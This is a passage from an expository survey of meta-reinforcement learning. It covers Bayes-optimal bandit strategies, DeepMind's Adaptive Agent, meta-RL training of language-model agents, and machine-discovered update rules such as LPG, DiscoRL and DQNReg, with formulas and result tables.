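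Now suppose both arms give a reward with probability 0.1. The first pull, say on the left, probably loses. The strategy treats this as evidence for the right arm and switches to it, estimating a 0.82 chance of reward. That pull probably loses too, which brings $d$ back to zero, and the cycle repeats. In the long run, the strategy's estimated chance of reward averages about 0.68 per pull, but the true chance is 0.1. Further losses can't correct this, because the strategy initially gave zero probability to both arms being bad, and Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

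With only two equally bad arms, the error doesn't reduce the agent's reward. But suppose there is also a button that always gives a reward of 0.3, both in training and in the test. In training, pressing the button is never worthwhile, because the better-looking arm always has an expected reward of at least 0.5. The agent therefore doesn't press it in the test either, and earns a total of about 10 in 100 pulls instead of 30.

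The strategy can also lose reward with only two arms, because the worse arm may give rewards often enough to look like the better one. If the left arm gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the right arm with probability 0.9, and the strategy breaks ties at random, it settles permanently on the left arm about one time in six.

Wang and colleagues found that learning such a structure helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Training networks on bandits whose two probabilities always added up to 1, including the pair 0.9 and 0.1, hurt their performance on arms with unrelated probabilities. But networks trained on 0.75 and 0.25 did at least as well on the harder pair 0.6 and 0.4 as networks trained on that pair. This matches the calculation. Counting $d$ is the best strategy for every pair that adds up to 1, so the networks didn't need a new way of learning for the unfamiliar pair.

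### Why the training tasks become the agent's assumptions

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why the network should behave as if it used Bayes' rule, even though nobody gives it the rule. Suppose the network pulls left first in 1,000 training bandits whose two arms win with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Left is the better arm in about 500 of them and wins in about 450 of those. It also wins in about 50 of the other 500. So left is the better arm in about 90% of the 500 bandits that open with a win, and pulling it again wins about 82% of the time. The network learns from these outcomes, which match the Bayesian prediction because the tasks were drawn at random.

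In general, the meta-RL objective favours the policy that gets the most reward on average across the task distribution, using only what the agent has observed so far. This policy is called Bayes-optimal for that distribution, and it explores exactly as much as is needed to maximise average reward on those tasks. The training distribution becomes the agent's prior, its assumptions about a task before it has observed anything.

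Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked this on ten prediction problems and four two-armed bandits with known optimal solutions. The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal agents. The team then fitted a translation from each network's memory states to those of the optimal agent, and another in the opposite direction. The optimal agent could reproduce a network's outputs from the network's translated memory, but the reverse was less accurate. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need. For example, when predicting coin tosses, the optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the totals matter, but a network may be in a different state after each.

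The theory requires a network that can represent the optimal policy and a training process that finds it. Training can fall short even on a simple problem. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, Duan and colleagues found that RL² earned an average reward of 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network matched the Gittins index when they trained it to imitate that strategy. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but the outer loop's RL algorithm hadn't found it.

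The theory guarantees nothing for tasks outside the training distribution. Ortega and colleagues assume that the true task is one that training could have drawn, and they leave open how to design tasks that would make an agent generalise further. A real network may also behave less predictably than the ideal strategy. In training on the 0.9 and 0.1 bandits, that strategy would start with ten straight losses about six times in a million, so a network that follows it would probably never see such a start in 20,000 bandits. When both arms are bad, this happens 35% of the time, and the network would then be acting in a situation for which training had never adjusted its weights.

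One remedy is to change what the training rewards. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known", whereas people tend to be wary when they lack knowledge. The paper modifies meta-training to produce agents that are similarly sensitive to a lack of knowledge, and shows the effect in simple decision-making experiments.

The more common remedy is to train on a broader set of tasks. If just 1% of the training bandits had two bad arms, then after six straight losses, three on each arm, the probability of two bad arms would be 88%. A Bayes-optimal agent would give up on the arms and press the safe button. In principle, an agent can handle anything that its training distribution covers, however rarely. In practice, this depends on how much a distribution can cover and whether a network can learn it all.

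### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, the most ambitious attempt of this kind outside language models. The agent trained in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks. Each task has a layout, some objects, a goal, and rules for what happens when certain objects meet. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close. The program can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory.

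The method is essentially RL² on a much larger scale. A plain recurrent network couldn't adapt in this world, so the team used a transformer that can look back over its stored history. The version for solo tasks had 353 million parameters, and the largest version, which also learned to cooperate with a partner, had 533 million. The solo agent trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play at the game's own speed. An automatic curriculum chose tasks near the limit of the agent's ability from a pool of 25 billion, and the agent had one to six attempts at each.

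Extra attempts improved the agent's score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its median score rose with further attempts at least as steeply as human players' did. It typically tried different combinations of objects until something worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. The players reported lag, so the comparison of learning speed is more trustworthy than that of final scores.

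Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, so more variety in training helped. The gap was especially clear on the tasks where agents did worst, and it was wider for the larger of the two networks tested. Larger networks and longer memories also raised scores more after several attempts than on the first, so they seem to have improved how well agents learn from their attempts.

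The agent's failures also fit the theory. People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, which requires using one object to move another, but the agent couldn't. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The agent stopped improving after 13 attempts, much as the RL² maze agent had stopped after two. When the team allowed up to 24 attempts per task in training and lengthened the memory, the agent kept improving for more than half an hour. So an agent also learns from its training tasks how long to keep learning.

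The hand-designed tasks were new, but they used XLand's objects, physics and rule language. The results therefore show that one network can learn to learn across an enormous number of combinations of these elements, which the small experiments of 2016 left uncertain. The results provide much less evidence about tasks built from other elements.

### When memorising turns into learning

A network that trains on many tasks could memorise them all. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) looked for the point at which it starts to learn from examples instead. They made each task from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by applying one random transformation to the pixels of every image and shuffling which label went with which digit. A transformer received a series of labelled images from one task and had to predict the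 label of the next image. It could succeed only if it had memorised that task or could learn it from the examples.

Comparing accuracy at the start and end of each series revealed three stages. With few training tasks, the network was accurate from the first image and didn't improve, because it had memorised the tasks. With more tasks, it improved as it saw examples, but only on scrambles from training, so it was working out which stored task it was facing. With at least 8,192 ($2^{13}$) tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new scrambles, and even on images of clothing. This change probably happens because memorising takes up room for every task, while one general procedure works for all of them.

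The table compares the accuracy, after 99 labelled examples, of a transformer trained only on scrambled digits and a network that learned each test task by ordinary gradient descent. Guessing would be about 10% accurate.

| Test images | Meta-trained transformer | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 37.9% |
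| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The last two scores may be low because 99 examples are too few, rather than because the learning failed to transfer, since gradient descent did even worse. More importantly, a learned procedure beat a general hand-written one on data it had never trained on. This is better evidence of general learning than the Adaptive Agent's scores, because the clothing images weren't made from the same parts as the digits.

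The test favours the transformer, though. Gradient descent had to learn from one example at a time, and it usually works best with far more data. Kirsch and colleagues also found that the size of a learner's memory limits what it can do, a limit that ordinary training avoids by storing what it learns in the weights. Another method, with some useful symmetry built in, beat the transformer on all five datasets, which supports the case for structure. Classifying images also requires no exploration, unlike RL tasks such as bandits.

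The figure of 8,192 applies only to this experiment. The Adaptive Agent did better with 25 billion tasks than with 200 million, so its threshold, if it had one, didn't depend only on the number of tasks. Scrambling the pixels changes everything about a task except the need to learn from examples, which makes it unusually effective at forcing a network to learn, and few collections of RL tasks vary in this way.

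Another approach is to copy a learning algorithm that already works. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) runs an ordinary RL algorithm separately on many tasks and records each agent's full training history. A transformer then learns to predict the next action from a stretch of history that covers several episodes. Because the recorded agents keep improving, predicting accurately means choosing slightly better actions than the earlier ones. On a new task, the transformer uses its own attempts as the history and improves without any change to its weights. It needed less experience than the algorithm it copied.

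But the copy, like other memory-based learners, may be less general than a hand-written algorithm. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that many such models generalise poorly because they learn from scratch or from narrow data, and recommend starting from a pretrained language model instead.

### Meta-RL for language-model agents

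Pretraining gives a language model some ability to learn in context, but it doesn't reliably teach the model to explore. Ordinary RL may not help, because it scores each attempt separately and gives no reward for a failed attempt that reveals how the task works.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed the scoring. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. The return for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ includes what happens in later attempts:

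$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m > n} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from the rest of the current attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the return of a later attempt $m$, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ sets how much later attempts count. If $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0.6, a failed first attempt earns 0.6 when the second attempt succeeds with a return of 1, whereas it would earn zero under ordinary RL.

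The table compares this method with the best of four ordinary RL algorithms. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes.

| Task | Ordinary RL, first attempt | Ordinary RL, within three | Meta-RL, first attempt | Meta-RL, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

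After ordinary RL, the model gained little from extra attempts, partly because it tended to repeat itself. After meta-RL, it did worse on its first attempt at Minesweeper and shopping but much better over three attempts, as one would expect if it was using the first to gather information. Both methods trained on the same number of attempts, but meta-RL took about twice as long because each attempt could start only after the previous one had finished.

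All three tasks were familiar from training. To test transfer, Jiang and colleagues trained the model on four kinds of household chore in a text-based world and tested it on two others. It succeeded at cooling an object and putting it away 81.0% of the time, against 58.1% after ordinary RL, and at putting away two objects 50.2% of the time, against 36.0%. These are clear gains, but the new chores were similar to the training chores, one of which was to heat an object and put it away.

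Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, hangman, Wordle and blackjack, then tested them on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The reward was the number of successes in three attempts. On the third attempt, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 55% of mazes, compared with 45% after ordinary RL on the same games and 22% without either kind of training. In Mastermind it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 21% after ordinary RL and 27% without either. Practice at games can't explain the Mastermind result, because ordinary RL gave the model the same practice and made it slightly worse.

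Larger models gained most on the third attempt. Averaged over the two games, a 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, a much more powerful OpenAI model at the time, which is striking after 100 training updates on five games. But Mastermind is a lot like Wordle, since both involve guessing a hidden sequence from feedback on earlier guesses. The maze is a better test of transfer, and the advantage over ordinary RL there was only 10 percentage points.

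The games were also held out only from the last stage of training, and the pretraining data probably included text about mazes and Mastermind. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) warns that the overlap between pretraining and test data is often hard to measure, and proposes studying transformers trained on several smaller datasets instead. Hoppmann and Scholz similarly say that, without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to tell whether the abilities that emerge in large models are genuine meta-learning.

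Pretraining can't explain why meta-RL beat ordinary RL, since both started from the same model. But it may explain why five games were enough, while the Adaptive Agent needed billions of tasks. Meta-RL may mostly have taught the model to use a skill it already had, which is how Yue and colleagues interpret RL on mathematics problems. If so, the results support using meta-RL as a final training stage that needs few tasks, but they don't show that it is the source of general learning ability.

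By late 2026, the leading models could learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in context, which is far beyond anything in these experiments. AI companies disclose too little about those models for outsiders to tell whether training across repeated attempts contributed. Researchers are still developing meta-RL without language models. *METTA* (2026), for example, gives an agent one memory for adapting within an episode and another for combining evidence across episodes.

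### A transfer test that would settle the dispute

Supporters of scaling can attribute the language-model results to pretraining, and supporters of built-in structure can object that the Adaptive Agent was trained and tested only on XLand tasks. Neither set of experiments includes a comparison with an agent that keeps updating its weights during the test, as Sutton proposes. A test less open to these objections would give three copies of one network the same computing power. The first would train by meta-RL across repeated attempts, the second by ordinary RL on the same tasks, and the third by ordinary RL followed by further weight updates during the test.

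The test tasks would need rules that the training tasks couldn't have contained. People could invent these rules after training had ended, so that no model could have read about them in training. Some tasks should change a single rule and others nearly everything, to show how quickly performance falls as tasks differ more from those in training. A few should defeat every strategy that worked in training, like the bandit with two bad arms and a safe button. Each agent should get many more attempts than it had in training, and the main measure should be how much it improves between its first attempt and its last, because a good first attempt may only show that the task was familiar.

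If the meta-trained copy kept improving on the most distant tasks, and did so faster than the copy that updates its weights, its learned ability to learn could fairly be called general. If it improved less as tasks became more distant while the weight-updating copy kept improving, Sutton would have the better case. If ordinary RL with fixed weights did as well as meta-RL, advocates of scaling could fairly say that pretraining had already taught the network to learn.

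ARC-AGI-3 satisfies part of this, but it compares finished models whose training differs in many ways, so it can't show which kind of training caused the differences in performance.

Meta-RL's advantage would probably shrink as tasks became less like those used in training, but more slowly if the training tasks had been more varied. In both the Adaptive Agent and scrambled-digit experiments, transfer improved with more training tasks, but neither experiment showed transfer to tasks of a completely different kind. It would therefore be worth repeating the test with 5, 50 and 500 families of training games. If each increase widened the range of tasks the agent could still learn, the main obstacle would be the supply of training tasks. If the range stopped growing, the agent would need more than additional games: either better built-in assumptions or weights that keep changing after training.

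## Can machines discover better learning algorithms than people?

An agent whose weights keep changing needs a rule for changing them. In RL², the learned rule is part of the agent's network, so nobody can extract it to train another agent. Other researchers look for a separate update rule that can train new agents with different networks on different tasks. Such a rule would be a direct alternative to human-written algorithms, and Clune's second pillar depends on it eventually outperforming them.

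By late 2026, automated searches had found several learning rules that beat standard human-written algorithms on some benchmarks. None of these rules does so on every benchmark, and people still designed much of each one.

### How a machine learns an update rule

In most deep RL algorithms, the agent outputs a probability for each action and some predictions. The algorithm computes targets for these outputs from what happened, and gradient descent moves the outputs towards the targets. Hand-written algorithms use equations to compute the targets, while Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the method in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, uses a recurrent network with weights $\eta$.

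For each step of play, this network reads the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability of the action the agent chose, and the agent's predictions for the current and next states. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target $\hat y$. The agent's weights $\theta$ then move in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\pi\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{KL}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\right]$$

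The action becomes more likely when $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The other term pulls the agent's prediction $y$ towards its target. $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\alpha_y$ sets the term's weight. The prediction is a list of 30 numbers with no preset meaning, so the rule must learn how to use them. The network doesn't receive the agent's observations or its list of available actions as input, so the same rule can train an agent in a grid world or an Atari game.

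The rule starts with random weights, so it teaches nothing at first. To improve it, the outer loop trains a population of agents, each in its own environment, and computes the meta-gradient of their later returns with respect to $\eta$. Write one update as $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + u_\eta(\theta_k)$. The rule affects $\theta_{k+1}$ both through this update and through all the earlier updates that led to $\theta_k$:

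$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\eta} = \left(I + \frac{\partial u_\eta}{\partial \theta_k}\right)\frac{d\theta_k}{d\eta} + \frac{\partial u_\eta(\theta_k)}{\partial \eta}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Applying this $N$ times gives the derivative of the final return $J$:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} = \nabla J(\theta_N)^\top \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left[\prod_{j=k+1}^{N-1}\left(I + \frac{\partial u_\eta}{\partial \theta_j}\right)\right]\frac{\partial u_\eta(\theta_k)}{\partial \eta}$$

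with later factors of the product on the left. Each term in the sum follows one update's effect through every later update to the end of training.

The product can become very large or very small over many updates. If each update magnifies a small change by 10%, a hundred updates magnify it nearly 14,000 times, and if each one shrinks it by 10%, almost nothing remains. The computer also has to store or recompute all the intermediate steps. LPG therefore computes the meta-gradient over a short window of $K$ updates and treats the weights at the start of the window as fixed. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that such truncation biases the result.

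A small example shows how. Suppose $a$ is the effort that each update puts into improving the agent's predictions, $q$ is the quality of those predictions and $p$ is the quality of the policy:

$$q_{k+1} = q_k + a, \qquad p_{k+1} = p_k + 0.1\,q_k - a$$

Putting more effort $a$ into predictions slows the policy's progress at first but speeds it up later. If policy performance $p$ and prediction quality $q$ both start at zero, $p$ reaches $395a$ after 100 updates, so more effort is better. But within any window of 20 updates, with the starting values of $q$ and $p$ held fixed, raising $a$ by 1 lowers the final $p$ by 1. A meta-gradient truncated to that window would therefore reduce $a$. Averaging over more agents wouldn't correct this, because the gradient has the wrong sign in every window. LPG is vulnerable to this problem because its predictions can't help the policy until the rule has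 learned to use them.

One way to avoid these problems is not to differentiate through the learning process. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the rule's outputs and train each agent over a "lifetime" of 100 matches. They run four lifetimes from the same starting policies and reinforce the noise in a lifetime that went better than the other three. This avoids exploding gradients and the need for truncation, but it takes many lifetimes to separate useful noise from luck. Evolution strategies work similarly, but add noise to the rule's parameters, $\eta$, instead of its outputs. Goldie and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolution often found better algorithms than meta-gradients did.

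### From grid worlds to Atari

LPG learned its rule from three families of toy problems, with five variations of each. Two were grid worlds with objects to collect, and the third was a chain of decisions in which the first choice determines the reward that arrives at the end. Most of the agents were lookup tables.

On most of these problems, LPG beat A2C, a standard human-written algorithm that trains a policy alongside an estimate of value. LPG's predictions also contained information about value, although the researchers had not specified that they should. A small model could recover the true values from these predictions almost as accurately as from the output of a standard method of learning values. LPG did much worse when the researchers gave it a hand-written value function and let it learn only the policy update, so most of the gain came from learning what to predict.

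The researchers then used the rule, LPG, to train agents on Atari games without further meta-training. The agents outscored people on 14 games, but LPG trailed A2C, a human-designed algorithm, overall. Still, it is surprising that a rule learned mostly on lookup tables could train a deep network to play Atari at all. LPG's Atari results also improved as the number of toy environments used in meta-training grew.

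Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, kept LPG's design and changed the training tasks. Their method, GROOVE, trains one agent with the learned rule and another with A2C on the same grid-world level $\phi$, and compares the final returns:

$$\text{regret}(\phi) = V_\phi(\text{A2C}) - V_\phi(\eta)$$

A high score means that the level is learnable but the new rule isn't yet learning it well. GROOVE stores such levels and returns to them. The choice of levels matters a great deal. In a preliminary experiment, five hand-made levels produced a better rule than 64 random ones, and levels picked by regret did better than the same number of hand-made ones. On Atari, GROOVE scored higher than LPG on 39 games, lower on 17 and the same on one. It still performed well below the best hand-designed algorithms.

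Jackson and colleagues also tried measuring regret against a perfect policy, which one can calculate in a grid world. This worked less well than measuring it against A2C, the human-designed algorithm that GROOVE relied on to find weak points in its learned algorithm. They suspect that because a perfect policy needs no time to learn, comparing with it favors levels that are artificially hard.

### DiscoRL

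DiscoRL, from Oh and colleagues, is the strongest evidence that machines can discover better learning algorithms than people. It uses the same general approach as LPG at a much larger scale, with hundreds of agents training in parallel on complex games. Oh and colleagues discovered a first learning rule, Disco57, using the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. They then tested it on two collections they had not used in training: ProcGen, whose games generate new levels at random, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in 3D worlds. Adding both collections to the training set produced a second rule, Disco103.

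Oh and colleagues also tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL matches or beats the state of the art on several challenging benchmarks. DiscoRL also trained agents much larger than those used in the search. The rules improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied, continuing a trend seen earlier with LPG.

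Both rules were developed using Atari games, and Disco103 was also developed using ProcGen. Each new agent still starts from random weights, so its scores there can't come from memorised play, but the rules may suit those games particularly well. Disco57's results on ProcGen and DMLab-30, and both rules' results on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, are better evidence of a generally good algorithm, because each comes from games that weren't used to develop that rule.

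Disco103 is still partly designed by hand. According to Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, it includes a value estimate with a hand-specified loss, alongside the predictions whose meaning the search discovered. The search also took a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* reports that it used 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours.

### What happened when others used Disco103

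Google DeepMind released Disco103, so other researchers could test it in conditions its designers hadn't chosen. *GREMLIN* compares it with a rule learned with far less training, using games built from random neural networks instead of games designed by people. In each game, one network determines how a state of 32 numbers changes after an action. Half the reward depends on matching the choices of a second random network, and half on the score a third network gives the next state. The new rule trained on 16 of these games for 224.8 million steps, roughly 150 times fewer than the early DiscoRL rule needed.

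The experiment then trained new agents for 4 million steps on six human-designed tasks. The comparison includes DQN, a human-written algorithm that DeepMind introduced for Atari in 2013. DQN learns to predict the return from each action and picks the action with the highest predicted return. These scores are averages over five agents, and higher is better.

| Task | Untrained rule | *GREMLIN* rule | Disco103 | DQN |
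|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

DQN beat the new rule on all six tasks and on all 16 of the random games the rule had trained on. Training on the random games did improve the rule, which beat its untrained version in every case. One small run is weak evidence of what a longer search would find. The selection of games may also have favoured DQN, because the experiment kept only those that an algorithm closely related to DQN could learn.

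Disco103's losses to DQN on four of the six tasks are more telling, because it came from a far larger search. The test conditions differed from those it was trained for. The agents had small networks, read lists of numbers instead of images, and learned for 4 million steps, compared with 200 million in DiscoRL's own Atari tests. Tuning its learning rate for these agents might have helped. Even so, an algorithm that is better in general should remain better with a different network and a shorter training run.

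Luo examined how Disco103 uses its memory, which carries information from one update to the next while an agent trains. The main test was Catch, a simple game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. Luo multiplied all the rewards by a constant and checked whether the agent could still learn. With the memory working, the agent learned with multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo kept resetting the memory to zero, it learned only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The search had evidently found a way to adjust to small rewards, and people usually write a separate procedure for this.

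Luo then reversed the game's controls partway through training. Disco103 scored 0.516 higher than DQN on the measure of performance after the switch, but both algorithms learn from a store of past experience, and the two stores had different capacities. When Luo made the capacities equal, DQN scored 0.090 higher. Disco103's original advantage had come from how quickly old data left the store, not from a better learning rule. Comparisons between learned and hand-written algorithms are easy to get wrong in this way because many other parts of the agent can also differ.

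Disco103 was trained on games in which nothing else was learning. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, paired it with a partner that was also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07 over training. But when they paired the trained Disco103 agent with the untrained version of its partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before training, so the partner's learning had made up for the agent's decline. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard human-written algorithm for teams, both with its own partner and with partners it hadn't trained with.

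The results were different in Overcooked, a game in which players make soup together in a cramped kitchen. MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, because they had settled into rigid routines and kept colliding with anyone who didn't share them. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. The rule therefore transferred to a kind of problem absent from its training, and it did better than the specialised algorithm with unfamiliar partners. Its weakness is that it doesn't account for how its updates will change what the partner learns.

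Lee and colleagues trained a rule to handle that problem. Their agents played games such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. During the search, 40% of the weight went to games against a copy of the same learner, 40% to games against a simple learner that ignores the other's learning, and the rest to games against opponents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. The resulting rule uses only its own agent's experience and payoffs. It ranked first on average in tournaments across five games, even though some competing methods could inspect their opponents' policies or parameters. The games are tiny, but the result is consistent with GROOVE's results in grid worlds, where a learned rule also handled the difficulties that its training tasks contained.

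### Rules that people can read

A learning rule stored in a neural network's weights is hard to understand and to repair when it fails. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao et al., 2021) searched for formulas instead. It represented a loss function as a small graph of up to 20 operations, such as adding, taking a maximum or applying a neural network. The search kept a population of 300 graphs. It repeatedly picked the best of 25 random graphs, changed one operation in a copy of it and discarded the oldest graph in the population.

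The search covered about 20,000 candidate formulas in three days on 300 processors. Two shortcuts kept the computation manageable. The program fed each new formula random inputs to check whether it was equivalent to an earlier one, and about 70% were. It tested the rest first on balancing a pole on a cart, and about 40% of those failed.

Starting from random formulas and two training tasks, the search rediscovered the standard loss that DQN uses. With pole-balancing alone it found nearly the same loss, but without the discount factor. Starting from DQN's loss, it found something new. Let $Q$ be the agent's estimate of the return from an action, $Y$ the target that DQN would use, and $\delta = Q - Y$. DQN minimises $\delta^2$. The new loss, DQNReg, is

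$$L = \delta^2 + 0.1\,Q$$

Setting its derivative, $2\delta + 0.1$, to zero gives $\delta = -0.05$, so each estimate settles slightly below its target. The targets are built from later estimates, so the gap accumulates. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a task that never ends, the estimates would end up $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$ too low. This need not be harmful, because if all the actions' values fall by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. The extra term also counteracts DQN's tendency to overestimate values. Co-Reyes and colleagues found that DQNReg's estimates stay well below the true values, while its agents match or beat DQN's on almost all the small tasks.

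They also tried it on four Atari games, where it beat the published scores of DQN, an improved version of DQN, and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. In Road Runner, it scored 65,516, against 44,127 for the best of the others. This is a weak test because it covered only four games and took the baseline scores from other papers. The idea behind the formula also wasn't entirely new, since researchers had already been hand-designing ways to restrain value estimates.

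Lu, Kuba and colleagues, in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, narrowed the search further. They used Mirror Learning, a mathematical framework that covers many policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO. Each update in this framework picks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{D}(\pi \mid s)\right]$$

where $A$ is how much better an action is than the current policy's average, and $\mathcal{D}$, the "drift", is a penalty for moving away from that policy. The framework's theoretical guarantees hold for any drift that is never negative and that is zero, with zero slope, at the current policy. Only the drift is open to design, so that is what the team learned. They studied the resulting neural network, worked out what it was doing and wrote a formula with the same main features. Both the network and the formula achieved state-of-the-art results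 on simulated robots, and both transferred to new settings. Here a machine found the idea and people turned it into an algorithm that anyone can inspect.

### Asking a language model

Language models can propose new algorithms directly as code. Researchers first used DiscoPOP in 2024 to find loss functions for training language models on human preferences. It gives a model the results of earlier proposals and prompts it for another. Such a search typically tests tens of candidates, whereas Co-Reyes and colleagues needed thousands, because a model trained on the literature rarely proposes nonsensical algorithms. But its proposals may stay close to the ideas in its training data.

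*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to entire update rules. A candidate can be any program that computes a differentiable loss, and it can include its own extra networks. The agent's architecture, the optimiser and the training loop stay fixed.

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, to algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. One family of these algorithms keeps a running total, for every decision, of how much better each action would have done, and favours the actions with the highest totals. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, AlphaEvolve rewrote the rules for updating these totals and turning them into a strategy. Its best version discounts old totals according to how volatile they are. DAIR.AI's summary, *Discovering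 Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, reports that the algorithms AlphaEvolve found outperform state-of-the-art baselines.

This is cleaner evidence than most RL experiments provide. The algorithms are deterministic, and the researchers computed each result exactly by going through the whole game, so luck can't explain the gains. The transfer is more modest, because the search used four small games and the main tests used larger versions of them, such as four-player instead of three-player Kuhn poker.

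### Comparing the methods directly

Most of these studies compare a discovered algorithm with hand-written ones, but Goldie and colleagues compared discovery methods with each other. They applied several methods to the same parts of an RL algorithm, then tested the results on the training tasks and on new ones. Their language model was OpenAI's o3-mini, prompted in the style of DiscoPOP.

| Part to be learned | Neural network, learned from experience | Code from the language model |
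|---|---|---|
| The drift penalty | Better on the training tasks | Better on new tasks |
| A simple optimiser | Failed to learn in one of two settings | Better on both training and new tasks |
| An optimiser with many inputs | Much better | Failed |
| The same optimiser, with memory | Good on the training tasks, overfitted | Better on new tasks |
| A full LPG rule | Worked | Not possible, for lack of an algorithm to start from |

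The language model's code often generalised better to new tasks because it stayed close to the human algorithm it started from. The winning optimiser with memory was nearly the same as Adam, the most widely used hand-written optimiser, and the model's later attempts to use more of the inputs made it worse. The team also tuned the learning rate of the language model's optimisers separately for each environment, but did not do this for the neural rules.

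Goldie and colleagues also trained a second neural network of the same size to imitate the learned rule. This required no additional experience in the environments and sometimes improved performance on new tasks, perhaps because the copy smoothed out quirks the original had picked up. Automatically converting the neural rule into a formula worked poorly when the rule had more than a few inputs.

They conclude that language models are a good choice when there is a strong starting algorithm and few inputs to understand, while neural rules scale best to many inputs. The evidence is limited, since each method had only one discovery run per case. The comparison may also have changed, because o3-mini is far behind the models of late 2026, which might well make use of inputs that o3-mini handled poorly.

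A larger set of problems would help to test that. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, introduced DiscoGen, a program that generates such problems in 14 areas of machine learning. Each one tells an AI agent which parts of an algorithm it may rewrite and which datasets or environments it can experiment on. The program then tests the finished algorithm on others that it had kept hidden. An area with $m$ replaceable parts, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the code gives

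$$N = 6b\,(2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

problems. At least one part must be open to change, which gives $2^m - 1$ choices. Each dataset is for discovery, for testing or unused, and the last bracket removes the cases with nothing to train on or nothing to test on. The 6 comes from three possible goals and two starting points. One area of RL, with seven parts and four datasets, has $6 \times 127 \times 50 = 38{,}100$ problems.

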